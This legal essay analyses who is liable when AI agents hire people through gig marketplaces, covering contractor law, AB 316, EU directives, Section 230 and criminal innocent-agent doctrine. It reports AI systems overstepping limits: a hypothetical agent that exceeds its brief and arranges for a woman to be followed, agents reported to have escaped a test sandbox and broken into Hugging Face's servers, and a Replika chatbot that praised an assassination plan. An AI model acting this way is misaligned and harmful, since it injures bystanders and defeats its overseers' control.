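Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs, because the contractor decides how to do the job. The hirer can be liable if they chose the contractor carelessly, if the work is inherently dangerous, or if the law gives them a duty they cannot delegate. *Noble v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (Kingsley, 1973) gives the example of a motorist's duty to maintain the brakes.

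These exceptions mainly protect outsiders. In California, they seldom help a contractor who gets hurt, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Gonzalez v. Mathis* (2021). Luis Gonzalez, a window washer, slipped off a customer's roof from a path about 20 inches wide. He had known for years that the roof was slippery, and he had no workers' compensation insurance. The court refused to make homeowners liable for known hazards of this kind, even if the contractor could not reasonably have protected himself.

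| Reason to make the hirer pay | Can an injured outsider use it? | Can an injured contractor use it in California? |
|---|---|---|
| The hirer chose the contractor carelessly | Yes | No |
| The work is inherently dangerous | Yes | No |
| The hirer has a duty it cannot delegate | Yes | Usually not |
| The hirer controlled part of the work, and its careless directions contributed to the injury | Yes | Yes |
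| The hirer owns the land and did not warn of a hidden hazard | Yes, under the ordinary rules for landowners | Yes |

The court's reasons fit Gonzalez better than they fit someone doing a $25 errand. Contractors usually know their trade, and they can raise their prices to cover insurance. A person who accepts a fixed-price listing may have no relevant skill and no chance to bargain. But the court has already applied the rule to contractors who work alone and have no insurance, so a worker who makes this argument would probably also need to show that one of the exceptions applies.

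### Is a deployer responsible for its AI agent?

The contractor rule concerns the deployer's responsibility for the worker. A court must also decide whether the deployer is responsible for what its AI agent does, and scholars disagree about how best to decide this.

Some wrongs depend on what the defendant intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability for these wrongs by leaving the work to software, which does not have intentions as humans do. They want courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and to judge the people who design, maintain or use the program by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Their general principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an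 AI agent.

The obvious objection is that the law often requires intention in order to protect people who meant no harm. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had understood the effect on others, because people might otherwise be afraid to say things that are legal. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

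That reply is incomplete, because the deployer pays the damages and can be frightened. A better answer is that their objective standard usually requires only reasonable care, which a deployer can provide. It is less clear what should happen to a careful deployer whose software does something that looks deliberate. If the software's presumed intention were attributed to the deployer, the deployer would pay for a deliberate wrong that it neither wanted nor could reasonably have prevented.

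Agency law offers another route. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose letting courts attribute an AI system's conduct to a person or company without making the system a legal person. Courts would weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat that conduct as intentional. Attribution could work much like an employer's vicarious liability, so the victim might not have to prove that the deployer was careless.

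Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another has committed, and software that owes no duties arguably cannot commit a wrong. Gervais and Nay respond by separating an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. According to a summary of their article by the law firm Jones Walker, they hold that attribution "can operate without status". This is a sensible way to design the law, but a judge who follows the Restatement's view that software cannot be a legal agent may not feel free to adopt it.

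Attribution also fails if nobody can identify the deployer, a problem Shruti Rajagopalan raises in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Other theories of liability don't solve this problem, because they too need a defendant who can pay.

### How careful must deployers and developers be?

Herbosch would mostly keep the existing law of negligence for deployers. They have no special duty of care just because they use AI, but anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. For a deployer, this means choosing an agent that suits the job and supervising it where practical. Deployers who know more about the agent's limitations should take more care.

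He would be stricter with developers, making them pay for harm even if they had been careful, unless the harm came from a deployer's informed choice to rely on the agent. He argues on economic grounds that bystanders who do not know an AI agent is involved cannot protect themselves, so leaving them with the loss does not prevent accidents. The woman in the address-check case is one of these bystanders.

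Strict liability could make developers charge more for useful agents or withdraw them, even if the agents prevent more harm than they cause. Herbosch accepts this and suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost when an agent benefits society widely. That would compensate victims, but legislators would have to decide which agents to support.

Herbosch argues that a defendant in a negligence case only has to foresee the general category of harm, in reply to the common objection that negligence law is unsuitable because nobody can foresee what an autonomous system will do. The developer of a self-driving car, for example, can foresee collisions without predicting a particular crash. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, likewise rejects the argument that a developer should escape liability because the harm came about in a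 new or obscure way.

Herbosch's reply partly relies on AI systems being limited to specific tasks, and he concedes that more autonomous systems might cause entirely unexpected kinds of harm. That assumption no longer holds for agents that can manage a shop or break into another company's computers. Still, the deployer's goal narrows the kinds of harm an agent might cause. A firm that tells software to find out where people live can foresee that the software might intrude on their privacy.

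Causation can be a bigger obstacle. A victim must show that the harm probably would not have happened if the defendant had been careful, which is hard because humans make mistakes too. In some medical cases, courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when nobody can prove that better treatment would have saved them. Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI, or making the defendant prove that its carelessness did not cause the harm.

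### Can the victim sue over a defective product?

Product liability lets victims sue the company that made a defective product. Courts have sometimes treated software as a service, which would put it outside these rules, but Herbosch expects American courts to accept AI agents as products.

American law is strictest about manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. The maker is liable for these no matter how careful it was. A bad decision by an AI agent is more likely to count as a design defect. For design defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. Some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. For the address checks, an alternative design might be an agent that asks the deployer for permission before posting a new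 kind of job.

The weakness of this approach is that a mistake does not prove a defect, since every AI agent makes mistakes. Few people with a broken ankle could afford experts to explain how the developer should have trained its model. Herbosch suggests treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would not have to prove the developer was careless. They would still have to find the bad data and show that it led to their injury.

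The European Union has made such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

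The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a breach of privacy alone. The worker's ankle injury would qualify if a defect in the agent had caused the fall. The woman would be covered only if her frightening week had caused psychological harm that a doctor had diagnosed, such as an anxiety disorder.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence, including negligence by a deployer. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the defendant's negligence caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A victim who sues a deployer for negligence in the EU therefore still depends on national law.

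### What does California's AB 316 change?

California has taken a smaller step with Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy since 1 January 2026. Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence about the fault of other people or companies.

Nobody seems to have won with the defence that AB 316 forbids. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no successful example and described Air Canada's failed attempt. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared it might exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The version they opposed did not list the arguments that defendants could still make, but the final law does.

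AB 316 applies to the whole supply chain, from the company that built the underlying model to the business that uses the agent. A business cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, even if it had little idea how the agent worked. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the law does not create strict liability.

Suppose the woman sues the debt-collection firm in California. The firm can't argue in its defense that the agent decided on the surveillance on its own. But it can argue that nobody could have expected a tool for checking addresses to have someone followed. The two arguments rely on nearly the same facts, so a clever lawyer may be able to recast the first as the second. The second is riskier for the firm, because it invites questions about whether anyone read the listings or ignored the developer's warnings.

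The firm can also blame the developer. If a jury valued the woman's distress at $20,000 and found the firm 75% at fault and the developer 25%, their shares would be $15,000 and $5,000. In California negligence cases, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for distress, so the woman would receive only $5,000 if the firm had no money. AB 316 does not change this, and it does not settle whether either company owed her a duty of care.

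### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 may clarify how much care a developer must take with AI agents. It concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

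California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and did not monitor its experiments properly. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agreed, other developers would find it harder to argue that an agent's misbehaviour had surprised them.

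Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI complained the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but it could hurt OpenAI's case, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

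Even a clear victory for California would help an injured worker only indirectly. The reported claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. The state does not have to prove negligence. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, the case also will not show how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customer.

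Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns the chatbot ChatGPT, but it could produce a more direct ruling on a developer's duty of care.

### The broken ankle

The worker who fell through the porch step would be best off as an employee, because workers' compensation would then cover medical treatment and part of any lost wages, whether or not anyone had been careless. It is worth arguing that the worker was an employee in California, where the law presumes employment. In many other places, someone hired for a single $25 errand would probably be considered an independent contractor.

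A contractor would have a weak claim against the firm. Asking someone to walk up to a front door, as postal workers do every day, is not normally careless, and the firm did not own the house or know about the step. A human manager would probably have sent someone to the same porch, so the worker would struggle to show that the use of AI, or a defect in the developer's software, caused the fall.

The result could change if the worker wrote that the porch looked rotten and the agent answered that it would reject any photograph taken from the street. That reply would push the worker towards a danger the worker had just reported, so in California it could fall under the exception for a hirer whose careless directions contribute to an injury. AB 316 would stop the firm from blaming the agent's autonomy, and the messages would be strong evidence. The firm could still ask the court to reduce the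 damages because the worker knew the step was dangerous.

The debtor who owned the step did not hire the worker, so the contractor rule does not protect the debtor. Under California law, landowners must use reasonable care toward visitors and warn them of hidden dangers the owners know about or should have discovered. If the debtor knew that the step was rotten, the worker's best claim may be against the debtor. Home insurance might pay the claim, but an uninsured debtor could owe the worker damages on top of the existing debt.

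If the debtor had no reason to know about the step, the worker may get no compensation from anyone. Herbosch writes that tort law by default leaves losses where they fall. The worker could then have to pay a hospital bill of thousands of dollars after a $25 job.

### The woman who was followed

*Noble v. Sears* is a helpful precedent for the woman. Mrs Noble was suing Sears, the department store company, over an injury in one of its shops. Sears and its lawyers hired investigators for their defence. She alleged that one investigator got into her hospital room and tricked her into revealing a witness's address. A California appeal court held that an unreasonably intrusive investigation can violate a person's right to privacy. It cited a Florida decision that following someone can be unlawful if it is too intrusive.

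The court also ruled that whoever hires investigators may be liable for wrongs they deliberately commit in the course of the job. It allowed this part of Mrs Noble's case to continue but did not decide whether Sears had to pay.

Sears's investigator presumably knew that he was tricking a patient. The people who watched the woman each saw one small thing, mostly in public, and may have done nothing wrong. If so, the firm can't be held liable for a worker's deliberate wrong. The intrusion comes from the agent's plan, which combined their reports into a record of her movements, so her claim depends on holding the firm responsible for that plan.

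Ayres and Balkin's proposal would matter most here. Anyone who arranges for strangers to report a woman's daily movements can foresee that this will invade her privacy. A court that presumed the software intended that invasion could treat the plan as a deliberate intrusion. Under the agency approach, the firm might object that it never asked for surveillance. The woman could reply that the agent was still doing its job, which was to confirm an address.

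If a court rejected both approaches, she could argue that the firm was negligent. Requiring a human to approve any new type of job would have taken minutes and probably prevented the surveillance. But courts are often reluctant to award damages for distress caused by negligence unless there was also a physical injury. In 1952, the Supreme Court of California allowed a claim for fright that arose from a dispute over payments to a rubbish collectors' association, but that claim required intentional conduct.

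Proving poor supervision may also be difficult. Kingsley found no authority for making a hirer pay for inadequate supervision unless the hirer knew that the investigator could not be trusted unsupervised. A developer's warnings could help the woman. If the firm had read that the agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, it could hardly claim it had no reason to check.

Her simplest claim may be under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a US federal law written long before AI agents. It forbids debt collectors from doing anything whose "natural consequence" is to harass, oppress or abuse someone. The test is objective, so she would not have to show that anyone meant to frighten her. She could recover her actual losses plus up to $1,000. A collector can escape liability for an honest mistake if it had reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes, but this firm read none of the listings.

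The developer is a less promising defendant. American product liability usually requires a physical injury or damage to property, and the woman suffered neither. She could sue the developer for negligence, but would again have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate distress alone. The marketplace may be legally protected from liability for what its users post.

The firm would probably have to pay her first and then try to recover some of the money from the developer. Baker Botts advises businesses to check how their contracts with AI suppliers handle such claims. If the firm accepted a standard contract that caps the developer's liability at the price of a subscription, it may recover very little.

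## When must the marketplace answer?

An agent marketplace usually has to keep its own promises and account for the money it holds. American law seldom makes it pay for harm from jobs its users post, even after a complaint. European Union law also protects it, but a clear complaint can end that protection.

### What do marketplaces disclaim?

Marketplaces describe themselves as go-betweens. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* (2024) states that the company "is not a party to any Service Agreement", its name for the contract between a client and a worker. The company denies any control over whether tasks are legal. It also keeps the right to review what users post but accepts no duty to do so.

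RentAHuman's home page uses similar language: "We connect what you can do with people who need it." But it also advertises "a complete system for getting work done beyond the screen", which includes escrow and a way for agents to choose workers. A court would look at those functions as well as the slogan.

Claw Earn is a marketplace that pays workers through automatic programs on a blockchain. The company behind it goes further, denying in AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* that it guarantees or mediates any transaction. This denial is easier to believe if nobody at the company can move the money. RentAHuman's administrators can freeze a payment and decide who gets it.

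Some of the same terms help workers by making deployers responsible. A Taskrabbit client accepts full responsibility for anyone they authorise to book a task, and the worker may follow that person's directions as if the client had given them. The clause refers to a person, so it may not cover software. But users also accept responsibility for everything that happens under their account, even if they did not authorise it, so a client whose AI agent booked too many errands would find it hard to deny responsibility.

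Disclaimers bind only the people who accept them. The woman in the address-check case never agreed to any marketplace's terms, so those terms cannot take away her right to sue. They do not protect her either, since Taskrabbit's users promise to respect one another's privacy and she was not a user.

### How does Section 230 protect a marketplace?

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act is the main obstacle to suing an American website over a user's post. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) contrasts phone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, with newspapers, which are liable for what they print. Section 230 lets a website choose and edit posts as a newspaper would, without a newspaper's liability.

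Courts treat reviewing, editing and deciding whether to remove posts as publishing. Most complaints about a harmful listing concern one of these activities, because the victim argues that the site should have noticed the listing or taken it down. Even if an AI agent wrote the listing, it did so for a deployer, so the marketplace can still argue that someone else provided the information. A warning doesn't usually change the result, because courts since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) have generally let a site keep its protection after it learns that a post is harmful.

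A company is still responsible for its own promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had created fake Yahoo profiles of her, and men she did not know began to call and visit her at work. A Yahoo executive assured her that the company would deal with the profiles, but they stayed up for weeks. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected her claim that Yahoo had been careless about removing them, but let her pursue a claim that it had broken its promise.

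Section 230 also does not protect a site that learns about a danger from another source and fails to warn people. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men used a website to lure a woman to a fake audition, where they drugged and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner already knew about the scheme. The Ninth Circuit let her claim go ahead because the owner could have warned users without changing anything they had posted. She still had to show that state law required the owner to warn her.

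### What if the site handles the transaction?

*HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (Nguyen, 2019) drew a similar line between posts and transactions. Santa Monica had banned most short-term holiday rentals and made it an offence for websites to complete bookings for unregistered homes. Airbnb and HomeAway argued that this would force them to monitor and remove listings. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the city because a site could leave every listing up as long as it refused the unlawful bookings. The companies expected to remove listings that could not be lawfully booked, for business reasons, but the court did not accept that as grounds to strike down the law.

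Taskrabbit and Upwork both joined a brief in that case, and the court's reasoning could easily apply to them. A state might bar a marketplace from paying out on jobs from customers it has not identified. Like Santa Monica's law, this would regulate payments and not listings. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, a defender of Section 230, conceded in *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling* (2019) that the outcome was not new, but he criticised the court's language as too broad.

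*HomeAway* concerned a city's power to regulate. An injured person who sues a marketplace must also find a law that makes the marketplace liable, and courts disagreed on that point in two cases against Amazon. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and burned Angela Bolger. Another company had sold it through Amazon's site, but Amazon had stored it, taken her payment and shipped it in an Amazon package. A California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable for the battery, and that Section 230 did not apply because her claim depended on Amazon's role in the sale.

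In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a headlamp from another company caught fire and burned part of a house. Amazon had stored and shipped that product too. The federal appeals court for Maryland agreed that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, but Amazon won because it had never owned the headlamp and so was not a seller under Maryland law.

For a worker, the courts' agreement about Section 230 is more useful than Bolger's victory, because strict product liability covers goods and an errand is a service. RentAHuman also does much less than Amazon did in either case, since it neither stores nor delivers anything. But holding a worker's pay, taking a cut and deciding a dispute are RentAHuman's own actions, so a claim that it wrongly kept the money would not depend on treating it as a publisher.

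### What if it ranks workers or invites agents?

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers a site's recommendations. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit protected a website that had recommended discussion groups to a man who later bought fatal drugs through the site. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court refused to protect TikTok for recommending a choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died, because it treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. If a marketplace put a worker with a record of violence at the top of its results for home visits, and the worker assaulted someone, the victim would have a better chance in the second court.

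The marketplace also designs its own interface for AI agents, and a victim could argue that it did so carelessly. That argument succeeded at an early stage in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which parents brought after a fatal high-speed car crash. They alleged that a Snapchat feature for displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead because the parents were complaining about the feature itself, which could be dangerous even if nobody posted anything.

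*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) reached the opposite result on facts much closer to the address checks. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app, and sent hundreds of men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app lacked basic safeguards against this. The federal appeals court in New York decided that his complaint was really about the fake profiles, which another user had provided, and dismissed the case.

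RentAHuman would compare itself to Grindr, because its interface does no harm until someone sends it a harmful job. A victim's best reply is that the site built a tool that lets software hire many people quickly, with no check on large or repeated orders. But the victim would have to explain the danger without relying on what the listings asked people to do, which would be difficult for the woman who was followed.

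### What changes in the European Union?

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects companies that store users' posts. It applies to services offered in the EU even if the company is based elsewhere. Unlike Section 230's protection, this one depends on what the company knows. A company loses it if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly to remove it. In a claim for damages, knowing facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowing about the illegal content.

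Anyone can notify a host about a post. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could recognise from it that the post was illegal, without a detailed legal examination. Governments cannot require a host to monitor everything, and a host doesn't lose protection merely for voluntarily looking for illegal posts. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had already held in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) that a site can lose its protection by taking an active role, for example by helping sellers promote their offers. Ranking search results is weaker evidence of an active role than promoting particular offers, so RentAHuman would probably keep its protection if it only ranked results.

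The Act also requires many marketplaces to verify the identity of businesses that sell to consumers. This would do little for workers hired by AI agents, because on RentAHuman the worker sells the service and the deployer buys it. Small companies are exempt from the requirement.

A company does not get this protection for a service it effectively provides itself. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that Uber was part of a transport service and not just an online go-between. Uber had created a market for rides that drivers would not otherwise have offered, and it had "decisive influence" over how the drivers worked. It set the maximum fare, collected the money and could exclude drivers. The case was about whether Spain could require Uber to have a licence, so it did not decide who pays for an accident. Two years later the court treated Airbnb as an online go-between because hosts set their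 own prices and could find guests elsewhere.

On balance, RentAHuman looks more like Airbnb than Uber. It holds money and can exclude people, as Uber did, but posters set the prices and write the instructions, and people could already hire strangers for errands on other sites. The marketplace would also have to answer for text its own AI writes. Schneier describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries. A marketplace that used AI to rewrite its customers' listings might face the same argument.

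### What did the Russmedia ruling decide?

On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice gave marketplaces a more demanding duty under data-protection law. The case began in Romania, where an unknown person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's classified-ads site. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

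The court ruled that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning it shared responsibility for deciding why and how to use the data. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and had claimed broad rights in its terms to copy, distribute and change them. Taskrabbit claims similar rights over its users' posts, so a clause written to protect a marketplace could make the company more responsible in Europe.

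As a controller, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before it publishes them. Sensitive data includes information about someone's health, religion, politics or sex life. The marketplace must check whether the person placing the advertisement is the person it describes. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures to make unlawful copying harder. The protection for hosts does not excuse a breach of these duties.

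The duty to check beforehand would not cover most errands, because a name and a street address are not sensitive data. It could cover a listing that asked someone to photograph a woman entering a cancer clinic. Even an ordinary listing that names someone contains personal data, and the court's reasons for treating Russmedia as a controller might also apply to a marketplace that publishes one. If they do, the marketplace would need a lawful reason to publish the name.

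### Can a site refuse AI agents?

Other sites do not want AI agents as customers, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading test of whether they can use the law to keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

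Amazon relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling for Facebook against Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the ruling let a site shut out an outside company even though users had willingly given that company their passwords. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal and then cancelled it on 4 August.

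*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and therefore reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of AI agents into criminals.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, in which it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*,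 2026).

The August ruling leaves job sites with several ways to refuse agents. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate its users through its terms of service, so a site could close the account of a deployer that breaks those terms by sending an agent. A site can also block agents technically, as Amazon began doing that same September weekend with Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. But blocking works only if the site can recognise the agent, and Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself either.

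The ruling may not protect every agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court left room for a different result if an agent is more autonomous or communicates more directly with a site's servers. An agent that runs in its developer's data centre and spends a week hiring people is less like a browser tool than Perplexity's assistant is. Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the software company does for its users. Nobody yet knows how much the company would have to do before it became the one accessing the site.

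A job site that forbids agents and cannot detect them has a good excuse when one hires somebody. RentAHuman built an access point for agents and can tell which accounts use it, so it has less of an excuse for not monitoring them.

### Should marketplaces be liable?

Supporters of liability can argue that a marketplace can stop a harmful job more easily than anyone else. It receives every listing before workers see it, and only it can compare all the jobs from one account. Schneier would make whoever deploys an AI agent responsible for it. That is a sensible first choice, but it doesn't help a victim who cannot find the deployer. The marketplace has the account details, messages and payment records that could identify the deployer.

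Marketplaces also have the power to intervene. In Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy*, Amazon reserves the right to block any transaction it suspects is misuse. Checking jobs need not be prohibitively expensive. RentHuman, listed in Glama's directory of tools for AI agents, is a service for hiring Russian-speaking workers. It charges 20% on top of the worker's pay, or $5 on a $25 errand. A reviewer earning $30 an hour who spent two minutes on each job would cost $1 per job.

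Checking each job separately may achieve very little, though. The simple rules that Mehta and Deshkumar tested flag suspicious wording, and a request to check an address contains none. A human reviewer would have the same difficulty, because someone photographing a parked car could be working for a stalker, an insurer or the car's owner.

A marketplace that had to pay for every harmful job it missed would also have a reason to refuse lawful ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 jobs are part of a scheme to follow someone, and a screening system catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 500 lawful jobs, or about 55 for each harmful job it caught. If the marketplace rejected every flagged job, about 500 people would lose lawful work. If a person reviewed the flagged jobs first, fewer workers would lose work, but the marketplace would need enough staff to review them.

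The objection is much weaker if the marketplace compares the jobs each account posts. It could then pause the third job about the same person and ask the customer to explain. This would sometimes delay a real investigator, but that is a smaller problem than rejecting every request for a photograph of a house.

### The marketplace and the address checks

In the address-check case, the marketplace's position depends on the claim and on where the people involved live. The likely results are:

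| Claim against the marketplace | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly withheld $25 that it was holding for the worker | Good, if it broke its own payment terms | Good, for the same reason |
| It published a job that led a worker onto a rotten step | Section 230 probably blocks the claim | Weak, because nothing about the job looked illegal |
| It published the jobs to follow the woman | Section 230 probably blocks the claim | Weak if it did not know about them, unless the listings broke data-protection law |
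| It left those jobs up after she complained | Section 230 probably still blocks the claim, unless it promised to act | Much better, if her complaint made the illegality clear |

The woman would have trouble making a useful complaint. She has seen strangers near her home, but she doesn't know that they came from a marketplace. If one of them told her, she could report that job, but it might look like nothing more than a request to photograph a car. She would need to explain that several people were following her to give the marketplace a reason to look for the other jobs. If it found them all under one account and kept releasing the money, it could hardly still claim that it had merely connected people.

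Under European data-protection law, she could also ask the marketplace for a copy of the personal data it held about her and any available information about where the data came from. In the United States, she would probably have to sue the unknown customer and ask a court to order the marketplace to identify the account's owner. Courts regularly make such orders, and Section 230 does not give a site a general right to keep its customers' names secret. The payment records could then lead her to the debt-collection firm.

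## Who is guilty when small errands add up to a crime?

Someone who uses an AI agent to arrange a crime is usually guilty of it, even if the workers who carry it out don't know what they are doing. If the agent arranged the crime without being asked, there may be nobody to convict. A careless deployer can often be made to pay damages, but most crimes require more than carelessness.

### What makes something a crime?

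Most crimes combine a prohibited act with a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to US law for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require defendants to have acted knowingly, which means they knew the facts that made their conduct criminal, but not necessarily the law. A courier carrying a bag of heroin meets this requirement if she knows it is heroin, even if she believes heroin is legal, but not if she thinks the bag contains flour.

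When a crime is split into errands, the people who carry them out can do so without knowing the plan. Krook imagines an agent that plans a terrorist attack and hires one person to buy fertiliser and another to buy a backpack. Others rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will take place, and buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and none of the workers knows about the other errands.

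The JURIST commentator considers this a new problem because no earlier tool routinely gave instructions that its operator could not foresee. Human assistants have always done that, but one who secretly organised a crime could go to prison for it. Software cannot be convicted, because the law does not treat it as having a mind.

In an English case that Krook recounts, Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion on the app Replika in December 2021 that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise". Police later arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime.

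There was no second person to put on trial in Chail's case, but Krook argues that a human who had said the same things to him would probably have been guilty too. The Court of Appeal once suggested that a husband could be guilty of his wife's murder for answering "oh goody" when another man told him of a plan to kill her.

A few offences do not require the offender to know the important facts. In *Participating in Crime* (2007), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a driver who commits the offence of driving over the limit even though somebody secretly laced their soft drink with alcohol. A worker who unknowingly broke a rule of this kind during an errand could not rely on ignorance alone as a defence.

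### Innocent agents

English law has long held people guilty of crimes they carry out through others who don't know what they are doing. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a man asks someone to deliver a package without mentioning that it contains a bomb, which kills the recipient. The sender is guilty of murder, as if he had delivered the package himself. The courier is an "innocent agent" and has committed no crime.

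The Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975). Leak persuaded his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. The court accepted that Cogan had genuinely believed she consented, but it upheld Leak's conviction because he had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

Cogan was convicted of rape at trial and cleared only on appeal, as Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* records, although Krook writes that he was never charged. This matters for workers because an innocent worker may be cleared only after an arrest, a trial and an appeal. Cogan's defence would also fail today, because his belief in consent was unreasonable and English law has required such a belief to be reasonable since 2003.

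The doctrine fits some crimes badly. The Law Commission points out that only a married person can commit bigamy, so a bachelor who tricks a married man into a second wedding should not be guilty of it. Crimes that errands might add up to, such as theft or harassment, rarely restrict who can commit them.

An AI agent cannot be an innocent agent in the traditional sense, because the doctrine applies to people. That should make little difference when the deployer wanted the crime committed. A court can treat the software as the means of giving the order, much like a letter, and the workers as the innocent agents.

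### When is not knowing no excuse?

Workers lose this protection if they realise what they are involved in. They sometimes also lose it through wilful blindness, which Just Security describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. American prosecutors can use wilful blindness to prove knowledge.

In the best-known American example, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man accepted a stranger's offer of $100 to drive a car from Mexico to Los Angeles. He noticed a hidden compartment but did not investigate it. It held 110 pounds of marijuana, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction. The US Supreme Court later described the usual test in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The test is met only if defendants believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so merely failing to ask questions is not enough.

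On RentAHuman, this is a greater risk for people who open accounts for others to use than for people who check addresses. Someone who passes an identity check in their own name and then gives a stranger the password has an obvious reason to suspect fraud, while someone asked to photograph the name beside a door does not.

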